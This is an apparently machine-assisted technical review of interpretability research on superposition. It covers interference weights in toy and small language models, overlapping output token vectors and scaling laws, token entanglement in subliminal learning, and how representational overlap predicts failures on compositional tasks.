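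The cloud shows that training does not fix the values of these weights, but that would also be true if the weights made no difference to the loss. Bricken and colleagues raise this possibility for an extreme case. Two matching latents respond to "pone", an abbreviation for the journal *PLOS ONE* in citations, and predict the full stop that follows it. Their activations have a correlation of 0.98, but their token weights are negatively correlated. Only the full stop has a high weight in both models. Other parts of the model may already have made every other token so unlikely that its weight from this latent hardly matters.

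When they instead compared latents by their effect on the token that actually came next, latents with similar activations generally had similar effects. The useful weights are therefore similar across the models. But this comparison leaves out a latent's effects on all the wrong tokens, where interference would cause harm.

### A toy model with known weights

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) looked for the same patterns in a network whose ideal weights they knew. They used the ReLU autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues and treated it as a set of circuits that each copy one feature from input to output. The virtual weights are the entries of WᵀW. Ideally, each feature would have a weight of 1 to itself and 0 to every other feature.

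The model has 100 features in 20 dimensions, and each feature is active on 2% of inputs. If every feature's direction had unit length, the minimum total squared overlap, d(d − m)/m, would be 400. That total, spread over the 9,900 weights between different features, gives a typical unwanted weight of about 0.2 in size. The network can reduce the overlap by shortening some directions, but then it copies those features less well.

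Olah and colleagues give two definitions of an interference weight. Under the first, interference is the observed weight minus the ideal weight. Under the second, a weight is real if removing it alone raises the loss, and is interference if the loss falls or stays the same. A copying weight of 0.8 where the ideal is 1 contains −0.2 of interference under the first definition but is entirely real under the second.

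The two definitions also classify constructive interference differently. In the word autoencoder that Prieto and colleagues trained, "December" helps to reconstruct "Christmas" because their directions overlap. An autoencoder with room for every word would not need this weight, so the definition that compares weights with the ideal counts it as interference. But removing it should raise the loss, so the other definition would count it as real.

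For most of their experiments, Olah and colleagues used the effect on the loss. A histogram of the toy model's weights looked much like the Hebrew latent's, although it pooled the weights of all features rather than showing those of a single latent. They then retrained the toy model with a different random seed and plotted the two sets of weights against each other. The real weights were clearly positive in both models, and the interference weights in one were independent of those in the other.

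The toy model in these plots was undertrained because that made it resemble the language model more closely. In fully trained versions, the real weights agreed perfectly across seeds. The interference weights became more structured but still differed between seeds, so superposition can produce weights that vary with the seed even after full training. It is less clear why an undertrained toy model should resemble the language model best, because Bricken and colleagues trained the language model on 100 billion tokens, an unusually large number for such a small model.

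In another variant, Olah and colleagues used two groups of 100 features, and features from different groups never occurred together. The weights between groups varied more than the weights within them, and some were very large and negative, as the theory predicts for features that never occur together.

### Real and unwanted weights of the same size

In the copying model, most interference weights are smaller than the real ones, so a size threshold would remove them. The base64 latent suggests this won't work in a language model. Olah and colleagues therefore built a harder toy model, which computes an approximation to ReLU(Ax + v) instead of copying its input. A is a random matrix of ideal weights between 0 and 1, most of them zero, and v is a constant of −0.1. The model compresses 128 features into 16 dimensions. The features form eight groups, with real connections only within each group.

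In this model, real and interference weights overlap in size, and two seeds still give different interference weights. But Olah and colleagues had to search for settings that produced this pattern, and it disappeared when the model was trained to convergence. The inputs are also far from sparse, since each feature is active 30% of the time and about 38 are active at once in 16 dimensions. The model shows that superposition can produce the pattern in the base64 weights, but it is weak evidence that superposition did so. Olah and colleagues ask readers to treat all their results with low confidence.

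They also used toy models to compare ways of finding the real weights. Removing each weight in turn is too expensive for a large network, because ten million features have 100 trillion possible connections. They tried four cheaper scores:

- the size of the weight;
- its average effect on the feature it connects to;
- the same effect, with more importance given to cases where that feature is strongly active;
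- how often the weight has any effect at all.

Olah and colleagues counted a weight as real if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001. The scores that take little compute looked more promising when the researchers judged them by how much of the total benefit they preserved than by how many real weights they found. Missing many trivial weights matters less than missing one important one.

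Scores that depend on the target feature being active can undervalue weights that keep a feature off. Scoring weights by size ignores whether they are ever used. The total benefit in this comparison is a sum of effects that Olah and colleagues measured one weight at a time, and removing many weights together can have a different effect.

*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) tests removing interference weights together, using a toy model of them with 128 × 128 virtual weights. Its method learns to rank the weights, keeps the highest-ranked ones and sets the rest to zero. With a suitable cut-off, the filtered model had a lower test loss than the original. Removing the unwanted weights together therefore corrects some of the errors they cause in this toy model. The other methods compared had difficulty ranking the interference weights.

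Another approach splits a network's weights into components without first choosing features to connect. Shi and colleagues report that one such method recovers the known mechanisms in toy models with superposition. They say it is still an open question whether these methods can separate interference from intended connections. In one trained network, an adversarial search still found combinations of supposedly unimportant components that drastically changed the output when removed.

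### Measurements in a trained language model

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, measured how individual virtual weights affect the loss of a trained transformer. The model has one layer, 2.9 million parameters, a 256-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that uses sparse latents to predict the MLP's output from its input. With this replacement, the model can be written as about 331 million virtual weights connecting tokens, positions, latents and logits.

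The main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", in which the token "E" has to follow "IN". One path through the model leads from the current token to the logits without passing through attention or the MLP. On this path, the largest weight from "IN" goes to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight connects two tokens, so an impure latent can't explain it, though one might explain the weights in *Towards Monosemanticity*.

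The arithmetic of the loss helps to explain how such a weight survives training. Let w be a positive weight from the current token to a token that does not come next, and p the probability that the model gives to that wrong token. Removing the weight changes the loss by

log(1 − p(1 − e⁻ʷ))

This is always negative, so the weight always does harm. But when p is small, the harm is at most about p, however large the weight is. If other paths keep p at one in a million, the weight raises the loss by at most about a millionth of a nat, the unit of loss. The weight to "utions" is harmful, as the interference hypothesis predicts, but training exerts almost no pressure to correct it, as Bricken and colleagues suspected for the "pone" latents.

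Turner and colleagues found both helpful and harmful weights at every size. For a latent for Chinese text, the largest weights went to tokens that begin Chinese characters and were helpful. For a latent that responds mainly to the ends of French and other European words, the largest weights went to Arabic-script tokens and were useless or harmful.

Turner and colleagues tested a random sample of 7,765 weights and found that 47.6% were helpful on average, meaning that removing them raised the loss. Another 12.7% had no effect, and most of the rest were harmful on average, although many effects in both directions were too small to distinguish from zero. The harmful effects added up to about 8% of the helpful ones, so by this measure unwanted weights are common but do relatively little damage. Like the toy results, these sums assume that weights act independently.

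Turner and colleagues also scored each weight by how much it changed the model's output probabilities. "utions" ranks low on this score because a large weight to a very unlikely token barely changes those probabilities. Removing the lowest-scoring 70% of weights raised the test loss by only 0.01 nats, from 3.38, but left close to 100 million weights. The highest-scoring weights were all helpful, while the middle range contained both helpful and harmful ones.

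There is less evidence from larger models. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, Anthropic's researchers found many virtual weights between latents that were never active together across millions of tokens. They suggested that these were interference weights but, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge, gave no further evidence.

The measurements in the small transformer show that a trained language model contains large weights that raise its loss. They do not show what causes these weights, because Turner and colleagues define interference by its effect, counting any virtual weight through the residual stream that is useless or harmful. They argue that there would be no reason for the weight from "IN" to "utions" to be large if training could set each virtual weight directly. Unfinished training is another possible cause. Training made one pass through about 98 million tokens, and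 the loss was still falling when it stopped, so some harmful weights may be left over from the random starting values.

Longer training should remove such remnants but leave the weights that are unavoidable because there are too few dimensions. A more specific test is to use the formula for virtual weights to predict the weight to "utions" from the useful weights of "IN" and the overlaps between the vector for "utions" and the vectors for tokens that do follow "IN". The prediction should be accurate if the weight is a side effect of useful connections, but not if it is a remnant of the starting values.

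## Overlapping token vectors at a language model's output

The feature directions at a language model's output don't have to be estimated, because the output layer stores one vector for each token in the vocabulary. A token's logit is the dot product of its vector with the final activation. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The vectors for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens have a few thousand dimensions at most, so they must overlap. Whether this overlap makes the model's predictions worse is an open question.

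### What a narrow output layer cannot express

The logits for many contexts form a table with a row for each context and a column for each token. The table is the product of a matrix of activations and a matrix of token vectors, so its rank can't exceed the width m. If the true log-probabilities form a table of higher rank, no choice of weights reproduces them exactly. Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck.

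Godey and Artzi (2026) prove in *Lost in Backpropagation* that, despite this limit, two dimensions are enough to give the correct token a probability as close to 1 as desired, however large the vocabulary. For example, the token vectors can be spaced evenly around a circle. An activation that points along one token's vector then has a larger dot product with that vector than with any other, and lengthening the activation widens the gap until that token gets nearly all the probability. The model can therefore predict the right token even when neighbouring token vectors overlap almost completely.

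Placing token vectors on a circle causes problems when a text could continue in several ways. For example, the model could give "cats" and "dogs" half the probability each only if their vectors were next to each other. Two tokens have equal logits only if the activation is zero or points along the line midway between them, and unless the two are neighbours, other tokens then get logits at least as high.

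Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, estimated how many dimensions real text requires. They tabulated which tokens follow each four-token sequence in several datasets, then calculated how well a lower-rank table could approximate the original. Halving the error took 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions, and the error became negligible only after 10,000 to 15,000. But a poor approximation of the table can still give good predictions. When they froze trained language models and fitted new output layers of limited rank, performance dropped noticeably only below a rank of about 1,000, regardless of model size.

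### From squared overlaps to a loss

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, predicted how the loss caused by overlap should depend on width. They trained the ReLU autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues on up to 10,240 features, some more frequent than others, with an average of one active per input. They controlled superposition through weight decay. Ordinary weight decay shrinks the vectors of rare features to almost nothing, which they call weak superposition. Reversing the decay for short vectors pushes every vector towards unit length, so the network represents all the features, which they call strong superposition.

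Under weak superposition, a network of width m ideally reproduces the m most frequent features and drops the rest. The loss is then proportional to the combined frequency of the dropped features, so how it changes with width depends on the feature frequencies in the data. Suppose there are 50,000 features, with frequencies inversely proportional to their rank, as is roughly true of tokens. Features beyond rank 1,000 account for 34% of all occurrences, and those beyond rank 2,000 for 28%. Doubling the width from 1,000 to 2,000 would therefore lower the loss by only 18%.

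Under strong superposition, the loss comes from the interference that remains after the bias and the ReLU. When the vectors are spread out evenly, a typical overlap is about √(1/m), where m is the network's width. The best bias is of similar size, so it also shrinks as the network gets wider. The errors therefore shrink as √(1/m) and the squared errors as 1/m, so doubling the width halves the loss, almost regardless of how frequent the features are.

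Liu and colleagues fitted the loss in trained networks to a power of 1/m and found exponents close to 1, as predicted, for three very different frequency distributions. The exception was data in which frequency falls steeply with rank. Only about m²/2 vectors can keep their overlaps as small as √(1/m), so the vectors for the remaining features overlap more. If frequency falls faster than 1/rank^1.5, the loss falls faster than 1/m. Liu and colleagues observed this rule in experiments and gave heuristic reasons for it, but did not derive it.

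A language model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct token, so the argument needs another step. Suppose the final activation points along the correct token's own vector and has unit length. The logit z of each wrong token is then a small number proportional to its overlap with the correct one, and it adds

eᶻ ≈ 1 + z + z²/2

to the total in the softmax. The first term does not depend on width. The positive and negative values of z mostly cancel, apart from a remainder that Liu and colleagues attribute to correlations in the data. The squares all add up, and their sum is proportional to 1/m.

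This step works only if the length of token vectors stays constant as models get wider. If the vectors could grow freely, the loss in the example would approach zero at any width, just as it does on the circle. Liu and colleagues reply that the uncertainty of language limits this growth, because a model with very long vectors could hardly spread its probability over several tokens. They also found that the average length of token vectors depends little on model size.

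### The overlaps in open language models

Liu and colleagues then examined the output layers of four families of open models: OPT (125 million to 66 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion), GPT-2 (four sizes) and Pythia (70 million to 12 billion). Every token had a vector of nonzero length, so they concluded that the models use strong superposition. The mean squared overlap roughly followed 1/m, although they described the data as "quite noisy" and did not fit a line to them.

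This agreement is weak evidence about training, because vectors with random directions also have a mean squared overlap of 1/m. An output layer would pass the test before training began. For 50,000 tokens in 768 dimensions, random vectors average 0.00130, and the geometric minimum is 0.00128. Training can therefore leave the overlap close to the random value or raise it by clustering the tokens, but it can't lower it noticeably.

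The spread of the overlaps is more informative than their mean. In the toy models, the overlaps between well-represented features mostly varied much less in size than those between random vectors, so training had moved the features towards equal angles. The same comparison for token vectors could show whether training also arranges them to limit interference in language models. It would have to account for tokens with similar meanings, whose vectors may be close together for reasons other than a shortage of dimensions.

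### What the loss adds

Unlike the overlap measurement, a fit to the loss tests whether the geometry has the predicted consequence. Liu and colleagues evaluated the four families on four text datasets and fitted

loss = C/mᵃ + constant

with the same C and exponent a throughout, and a separate constant for each of the 16 combinations of family and dataset. The exponent came out at 0.91 ± 0.04. This is close to the predicted 1, though it falls short by about twice the stated uncertainty. They also inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06 for Chinchilla, a set of models trained to study how loss depends on size and data. Both values are far from the slow improvement expected under weak superposition when token frequencies are inversely proportional to rank.

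Wider models are usually deeper too, which complicates the fit. In the Chinchilla models, the number of parameters grows as the 2.52nd power of width. The number of parameters is also roughly proportional to depth times the square of width, so depth must grow as about the square root of width. A loss that depended only on depth, and was inversely proportional to its 1.7th power, would therefore produce the same exponent of 0.88 for width.

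Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, therefore gave width, depth and the amount of training data separate terms. They fitted about 200 Chinchilla results and found a width exponent of 0.98 ± 0.08 and a depth exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, found the six largest Pythia models consistent with losses that fall as 1/width and 1/depth, but acknowledge that the Pythia family covers too narrow a range of sizes to be conclusive.

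| Networks | Fitted width exponent |
|---|---|
| Toy models, strong superposition, exponentially falling frequencies | 1.01 ± 0.05 |
| Toy models, strong superposition, power-law frequencies | 1.0 ± 0.1 |
| Toy models, strong superposition, linearly falling frequencies | 0.89 ± 0.05 |
| OPT, Qwen2.5, GPT-2 and Pythia | 0.91 ± 0.04 |
| Chinchilla, inferred from total size | 0.88 ± 0.06 |
| Chinchilla, with a separate term for depth | 0.98 ± 0.08 |

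Superposition does not always lead to an exponent of 1, however. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) reports an exponent of 1.30 ± 0.01 for a related toy model in which a student network learns from a teacher. *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) reports that the original autoencoder's loss follows the 1/m law only above a critical width when the features are equally frequent and training uses no reversed weight decay. Below that width, the network represents more than m features but still leaves some out, and extra width lowers the loss only slowly.

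Their analysis explains the critical width as the point where dropping a feature and representing it add equally to the loss. Dropping a feature adds the same amount at any width, while representing it causes interference that diminishes as the network gets wider. For d features, of which k are active on average, the critical width is about k log(d/k), up to a constant factor. With 10,000 features and 50 active, k log(d/k) is about 265. Above the critical width, the loss grows roughly as the square of the number of active features. In the earlier toy models, with between one and about seven active features, Liu and colleagues had found it roughly proportional to that number. Measuring a language model's loss at different widths cannot show which of these relationships holds, because nobody knows how many features are active in the model.

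### Other reasons for wide models to do better

Liu and Gore describe a different explanation as the mainstream view. If the skills or facts a model has to learn follow a power law in frequency, and the model learns the common ones first, the loss will follow a power law too. This happens under weak superposition. The exponent should then change with the training data, whereas strong superposition predicts an exponent of about 1 for most data. Training otherwise identical models on texts with different frequency distributions would help decide between the two explanations. Comparing published model families is less useful, since their data, training and architecture all differ.

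Averaging can also make loss fall as 1/m, without any overlap. If many parts of a network do the same job with independent errors, the squared error of their average is inversely proportional to their number. Liu and colleagues mention a model of this kind but think it applies mainly to networks with more parameters than their task requires. Liu and Gore do use averaging across layers to explain why loss falls with depth.

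Godey and Artzi varied the rank of the output layer while keeping the width of the rest of the model fixed. They trained eight models of about two billion parameters with the same 4,096-dimensional transformer and output layers restricted to ranks from 32 to 4,096. Each increase in rank lowered the loss. The highest-rank model needed 700 million tokens to match the final loss that the lowest-rank model reached after about 11 billion. The restricted models had slightly fewer parameters, but Godey and Artzi consider this difference too small to explain the differences in loss.

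The experiment shows that having too few output dimensions does harm. Godey and Artzi think this is because the earlier layers learn from a badly distorted signal, more than because of errors in the readout. During training, the correction for each prediction is a list with one number per token. It passes backwards through the output layer to reach the earlier layers, and the output layer keeps only the part that fits into its few dimensions. In GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3, the lost part had 95–99% of the length of the original correction.

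They tested this explanation with an artificial language in which each text repeats a single symbol. A transformer can represent the language almost perfectly with very few output dimensions, because each text has only one correct continuation. But a transformer with 576 dimensions had more and more trouble learning it as the vocabulary grew from 1,024 symbols to 131,072, and at the largest size no learning rate they tried worked properly. Overlap between token vectors did not prevent a correct readout, so the difficulty must have come from learning.

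Godey and colleagues also saw little effect when they gave wide, frozen models a new output layer of rank 1,000 to 2,000 after the rest of the network had finished training. If errors in the readout were the main problem, this change should have clearly hurt the models. Interference between features in earlier layers could still contribute to the 1/m law, but the token vectors provide no direct evidence of it.

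### Entangled tokens

Overlap should also link the probabilities of particular tokens. If the final activation moves along the vector for "owl", the logit of every other token changes in proportion to the dot product of its vector and the "owl" vector. Between random vectors in 768 dimensions, a typical overlap is 0.036 in size, but the largest positive overlap between "owl" and any of 1,000 number tokens would be about 0.12. If all vectors have the same length, raising the logit of "owl" by 5 would raise the logit of that number token by about 0.6, making it 1.8 times as likely relative to a token that doesn't overlap with "owl". Moving the activation along the number token's vector would likewise raise the logit of "owl".

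Zur and colleagues (2025) call such links token entanglement and propose that they explain subliminal learning. In the standard example, which *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) attributes to Cloud and colleagues (2025), a teacher model prompted to prefer owls writes lists of numbers. A student model fine-tuned on those lists shows a preference for owls. If entanglement is the cause, the teacher's preference makes certain numbers more common in the lists, and learning to produce those numbers makes the student more likely to say "owl".

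*Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* distinguishes four kinds of link between an animal and a number: their probabilities rise and fall together, their output vectors point in similar directions, the animal can be read from a hidden activation, or that activation controls the answer. Evidence for one does not establish the others. Tokenization can also mislead. In two Qwen models, the effect appeared to reverse for numbers made up of several tokens, but the reversal disappeared when the comparison was limited to numbers of the same length.

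*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports an experiment that changed the overlap directly. The experimenters trained one student, then replaced only the preferred token's output vector with various substitutes. They measured each substitute's overlap with the average vector of the token's nearest neighbours. None of the preference appeared when the substitute was a random direction, the vector of a distant token, or the token's own vector with the overlap removed. Across 27 substitutes, the logit increased more when the overlap was greater (rank correlation 0.73).

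Overlap therefore carried the preference at this student's output. But a random direction, which also overlaps slightly with every token, transmitted nothing. The transfer seems to depend on vectors that are closer together than a shortage of dimensions would make them. In a version of the experiment with number sequences, the preferred token was a digit, and 36 of its 40 nearest neighbours were other number tokens. Their vectors may be similar because the tokens have similar uses, whereas the owl example requires a link between unrelated tokens.

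Entanglement does not appear to be necessary for subliminal learning, since Schrodi and colleagues (2025) found the transfer without entangled tokens. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) traces the transfer to the chat template, the fixed text that marks the start and end of each message. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additions to them. The transfer persisted when these additions were active only at the template's tokens and disappeared when they were active only at the other tokens. Fine-tuning without a chat template also prevented it. The overlap between "owl" and a number is the same with or without a template, so it can't by itself explain why the transfer depends on one.

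## Failures to combine two concepts with overlapping representations

Many tasks require a model to use two concepts together, such as the author of a book and the year a person was born. If interference causes errors, a model that handles each concept well on its own should fail more often when combining concepts whose directions overlap more. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, tested this prediction on ordinary inputs, without changing the model's activations. They measured the overlap on prompts that each contain only one of the concepts, then checked whether it predicted which combinations the model would get wrong. They hope to use this method to find difficult test cases without running every combination.

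### The interference score

Lu and colleagues represent each concept i in a combination by a direction aᵢ. For each direction, they add up the absolute values of its cosines with the others. The largest total is the combination's score:

CI = maxᵢ Σⱼ |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|

Here j runs over the other concepts in the combination. CI stands for "compositional interference", although the score measures overlap, not errors. Its mathematical name is local cumulative coherence, where "coherence" means overlap, "cumulative" refers to the sum, and "local" means that only the directions in this combination count. If three concepts have pairwise cosines of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1, each concept belongs to two of the three pairs, so the totals are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and the score is the largest, 0.7. For two concepts, the score is the absolute cosine.

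The score leaves out much of the interference that superposition predicts, because it includes only the concepts that the task combines, while the error in the readout equation depends on every active feature. Even if superposition causes many of a model's failures, the score may predict only some of them.

### Why noise makes overlap matter

Overlap alone need not cause errors. Suppose an activation contains two features with values f₁ and f₂, whose directions are unit vectors with cosine similarity c. Projecting the activation onto these directions gives f₁ + cf₂ and cf₁ + f₂. Unless the directions lie on the same line, these two equations determine both values exactly. Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, extends this result to cases with more features than dimensions, as long as few features are active at once.

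If every direction carries independent noise with standard deviation σ, solving the same equations gives each value with an error of σ/√(1 − c²). The error is 1.15σ for a cosine of 0.5, 2.3σ for 0.9, and 7.1σ for 0.99. It grows because a decoder has to use the small difference between two similar directions to tell them apart, and dividing by that difference magnifies the noise.

Lu and colleagues base their score on a more general theorem by Adcock and colleagues, which guarantees that the recovery error stays in proportion to the noise if the layer is wide enough. The required width grows with the local cumulative coherence, so in a layer of fixed width, a combination with a high score may fall outside the guarantee. Recovery may still succeed in that case, because the theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary. The theorem also concerns a good decoder that someone could build,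 while a trained network may use a worse one.

They address this last point with their own theorem about linear decoders. If each of the network's reading directions differs from a nearly perfect one by at most η, the extra error in any reading is at most η times the length of the activation. Two features with the value 1 produce an activation of length √(2 + 2c). This is 1.41 for perpendicular directions and 2 for identical ones, so overlap between two such features can raise this error bound by at most 41%. Negative overlap lowers the bound, yet the score treats positive and negative overlap alike. The theorem therefore gives only limited support for the score.

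### Commands in small transformers

SCAN is an artificial language in which a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Lu and colleagues trained 24 small transformers on it, each with a width of 8, 12, 32 or 64 and using between 4% and 80% of the training commands. They then gave each new command a score based on the directions of the concepts in it.

A little over half of these networks had accuracies between 20% and 99%. In all of those, ranking commands by score identified difficult ones significantly better than a random order did. However, the score was only weakly related to whether a network answered an individual command correctly. The strongest correlation was −0.283, and the median over all 24 networks was about −0.08. Three networks had small positive correlations, but they answered more than 99% of the commands correctly, so there were few failures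 to predict.

| Width | Accuracy, 4% of commands | Correlation, 4% | Accuracy, 16% of commands | Correlation, 16% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16.9% | −0.067 | 76.7% | −0.075 |
| 12 | 70.3% | −0.283 | 99.0% | −0.112 |
| 32 | 79.4% | −0.183 | 98.3% | −0.045 |
| 64 | 79.2% | −0.219 | 98.5% | −0.139 |

If the failures came from a shortage of dimensions, wider networks should make fewer of them. The narrowest networks performed much worse, but doubling the width from 32 to 64 made almost no difference. SCAN's commands use only 13 words, so a network with 64 dimensions could give each word its own perpendicular direction, though it also has to represent other things, such as word order. Its remaining errors probably come more from training on only 4% of the commands. The score still predicted some of these errors, so overlap can accompany failure even when dimensions are not obviously scarce.

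Command length is a confound, because longer commands give the network more opportunities for error and add more terms to the score. Lu and colleagues repeated the ranking separately for each command length, using the average cosine instead of the largest total. The trend mostly persisted, but it was weakest for commands with only two concepts, which are the simplest case of the prediction. Many of the failures on these commands were miscounts, such as three jumps for "jump twice", which suggests that the network had confused one operator with another rather than the action with the operator. If "twice" and "thrice" have similar directions, this confusion would be alternating interference, which the score misses because it compares only concepts that appear in the same command.

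They also checked how often the concepts occurred, separately and together, in the training data, and concluded that these frequencies did not explain the result. As another control, they trained 75 networks on the same data with different random seeds. If the score reflected only the data, a network's own geometry should predict its failures no better than another network's geometry does. On average, a network's own geometry ranked 42.07 out of 75, slightly better than the 38 expected by chance. A network's own geometry seems to matter, but the small advantage suggests that much of the score's predictive power comes from something all the networks share.

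### Two-hop questions

A two-hop question such as "What is the birth year of the author of *1984*?" combines two single questions, one of which depends on the answer to the other. Lu and colleagues tested the open language model Llama-3.2-3B on 26 sets of two-hop questions. Some sets used facts about people and works, while others used less common combinations, such as adding 8 to a number and saying whether the result is odd or even. They kept only cases in which the model answered both single questions correctly, so missing knowledge should not explain the failures. They used the model's activations at the last token of each single question as the directions.

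When the two-hop questions were grouped into bins by score, the correlation between score and accuracy across bins was −0.855. For individual questions it was only −0.210, so the score accounted for about 4% of the variation in whether an answer was correct.

Both correlations can describe the same relationship. If accuracy falls linearly as the score rises, with a correlation of −0.21 for single questions and a failure rate of 78%, sorting the questions into bins of 100 would give a correlation of about −0.9. Averaging within each bin removes most of the variation that the score doesn't explain. The binned correlation shows that the trend is regular, but it is weak evidence of how well the score predicts any one failure.

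The area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC) is a better measure for individual questions. If the questions are ranked from highest score to lowest, we can note at each failure what share of the questions so far were failures. PR-AUC is roughly the average of these shares. A random ranking gives the overall failure rate, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows the results for Llama and two other open models that Lu and colleagues tested. A negative correlation means that accuracy falls as the score rises.

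| Model | Correlation, single questions | Correlation, bins | Failure rate | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.210 | −0.855 | 0.784 | 0.873 |
| OLMo-7B | −0.146 | −0.902 | 0.786 | 0.836 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −0.207 | −0.914 | 0.603 | 0.699 |

Ranking by the score does better than a random order in every model, achieving 23% to 41% of the largest possible improvement. OLMo has a stronger binned correlation than Llama but a weaker one for single questions, so the binned figures are also unreliable for judging which model the score works best for.

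### What the cosines measure

Prompts with the same format or kind of task have similar activations at the end of the prompt whatever their content, and this similarity can dominate the cosine. Lu and colleagues therefore grouped the activations into clusters and subtracted each cluster's mean before computing the score. For single questions in Llama, the correlation was −0.210 with this step and +0.178 without it, meaning that without it more overlap went with more correct answers.

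They had a good reason to subtract the means. Within each pair of clusters, the uncorrected score already predicted failures, but typical overlaps differed between clusters, which hid the trend when they pooled all the questions. A network can also cancel a constant offset with a bias, so the offset need not cause interference. The choice of clusters is a weaker point, because they picked Llama's clusters by looking at plots of the activations. However, the score still worked for OLMo and Qwen, where they used k-means, an automatic grouping method, so hand-picked clusters are unlikely to explain the whole result.

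Lu and colleagues also had a free choice of layer. They chose the one that worked best on development data and then evaluated the score on separate test data, which keeps the choice from inflating the test results. However, this tests only whether overlap at some layer predicts failure, not whether overlap at the layer where the model combines the concepts does. They suggest that middle layers work best because both concepts have to be present there. The selected layer was 13 out of 27 in Llama, but 37 out of 48 in Qwen2.5-14B, well past the middle. A stricter test would locate the combination step by other means and measure the overlap there.

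Even a centred activation is not a pure concept direction. "Author of *1984*" and "birth year of George Orwell" both involve Orwell, so their activations may overlap because they share content, not because the model lacks space. Such overlap could be useful. In OLMo and Qwen, the trend was uneven among roughly the 10% of questions with the highest scores. Lu and colleagues suggest that some of these questions may benefit from the constructive interference that Prieto and colleagues describe.

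### Facts in other languages

A model may answer a factual question correctly in English and fail on the same question in Korean. Lu and colleagues treat this as a failure to combine a fact with a language. They rely on earlier evidence that models convert a foreign-language question into a language-independent form, retrieve the answer, and express it in the original language. If a model instead stored the fact separately in each language, it wouldn't need to combine the fact with a language.

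They took each fact's direction from the question in English. For each language, they collected activations on 1,200 passages of ordinary text and found a set of perpendicular directions that captured most of the variation. The score is the sum of the absolute cosines between the fact's direction and each of these directions, so the question doesn't need to be translated.

This sum depends partly on how the axes are oriented within the language's subspace. If the subspace is a plane, a fact direction along one axis scores 1, while one halfway between the axes scores 1.41, even though both lie entirely in the plane. Using the length of the fact's projection onto the subspace would avoid this problem.

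In Llama-3.2-3B, the score predicted failures better than chance in all ten languages. The PR-AUC exceeded the failure rate by 0.059 (Korean) to 0.200 (Dutch). Correlations for single questions ranged from −0.081 (Chinese) to −0.288 (Dutch). Lu and colleagues analysed each language separately, so differences between languages in the amount of training data or similarity to English can't explain these results.

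Lu and colleagues repeated the test with Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. The score's PR-AUC was higher than the failure rate in 19 of 20 combinations of model and language, and the difference was significant in 18. The exception was Chinese in Qwen, where the PR-AUC was 0.226 and the failure rate was 0.237. Qwen's training data contained a lot of Chinese, so the model may retrieve some facts directly in that language. This would explain the exception, but they did not test it.

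Predictions for whole topics, such as national capitals, were less reliable. With 20 topics per language, one analysis found a significant negative correlation between overlap and accuracy in Russian, Japanese and Korean. Another, which used rank correlations and held-out facts, found a significant negative correlation in Dutch, Spanish, Hungarian, Ukrainian and Korean. Korean was the only language in which both analyses found a significant correlation.

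Comparisons within a language don't rule out differences between facts as the cause of failures. An obscure fact may be hard to retrieve in any language other than English, and its activation may also be unusual. Because the same facts appear in every language, researchers could test whether a fact's overlap with Korean predicts failure in Korean better than its overlap with Dutch does. It should not if the difficulty comes only from the fact itself.

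### Similar concepts may be hard to combine anyway

Directions often overlap because concepts are similar in meaning. *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning* (2024) reports that concepts from different attributes, such as "blue" and "cube", have roughly perpendicular directions and can be combined, while concepts from the same attribute, such as "red" and "green", overlap more and can't be combined. A surface can't be both red and green all over, so extra dimensions would not make that combination possible.

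The same problem affects a similar result in models that process images and text. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, studied versions of Qwen, InternVL and Gemma with 7 to 12 billion parameters. They extracted vectors for colours and shapes and compared the cosines between them with the models' performance on visual search and on judging how similar two colours are. More overlap correlated with more errors or lower confidence.

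The models also use these vectors. Replacing the "red" component of an activation with the "blue" one made Qwen describe a red rose as blue. This supports treating the vectors as proxies for features, but it doesn't test whether overlap between them causes errors.

In these models, similar hues have similar vectors. A model with unlimited space might still arrange colours this way, because the arrangement helps it apply what it learns about one shade to another. Savietto and colleagues argue that such structure makes concepts easier to generalise but also easier to confuse. If they are right, overlapping representations can cause failures even without superposition.

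Training data could also cause both the overlap and the failures. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) found in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* that vision models got better at new combinations when training included more varied concepts and combinations, but not when it only included more data of the same kind. In the SCAN experiments, networks trained on few commands grouped the directions for actions together and those for operators together, while broader training coverage spread the directions out. A network trained on few combinations of concepts may therefore have overlapping directions and make more errors, even if neither causes the other. The frequency controls address this possibility for SCAN. Among language models, OLMo would be a good one to test because its training data is public, so researchers could count how often two concepts occur together.

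A correct answer to a single-hop question also doesn't show how firmly the model knows the fact. If the model only narrowly favors the right answer on each hop, a small disturbance from the longer prompt may make it fail. Researchers could rule this out by comparing two-hop questions whose single hops the model answers with equal confidence.

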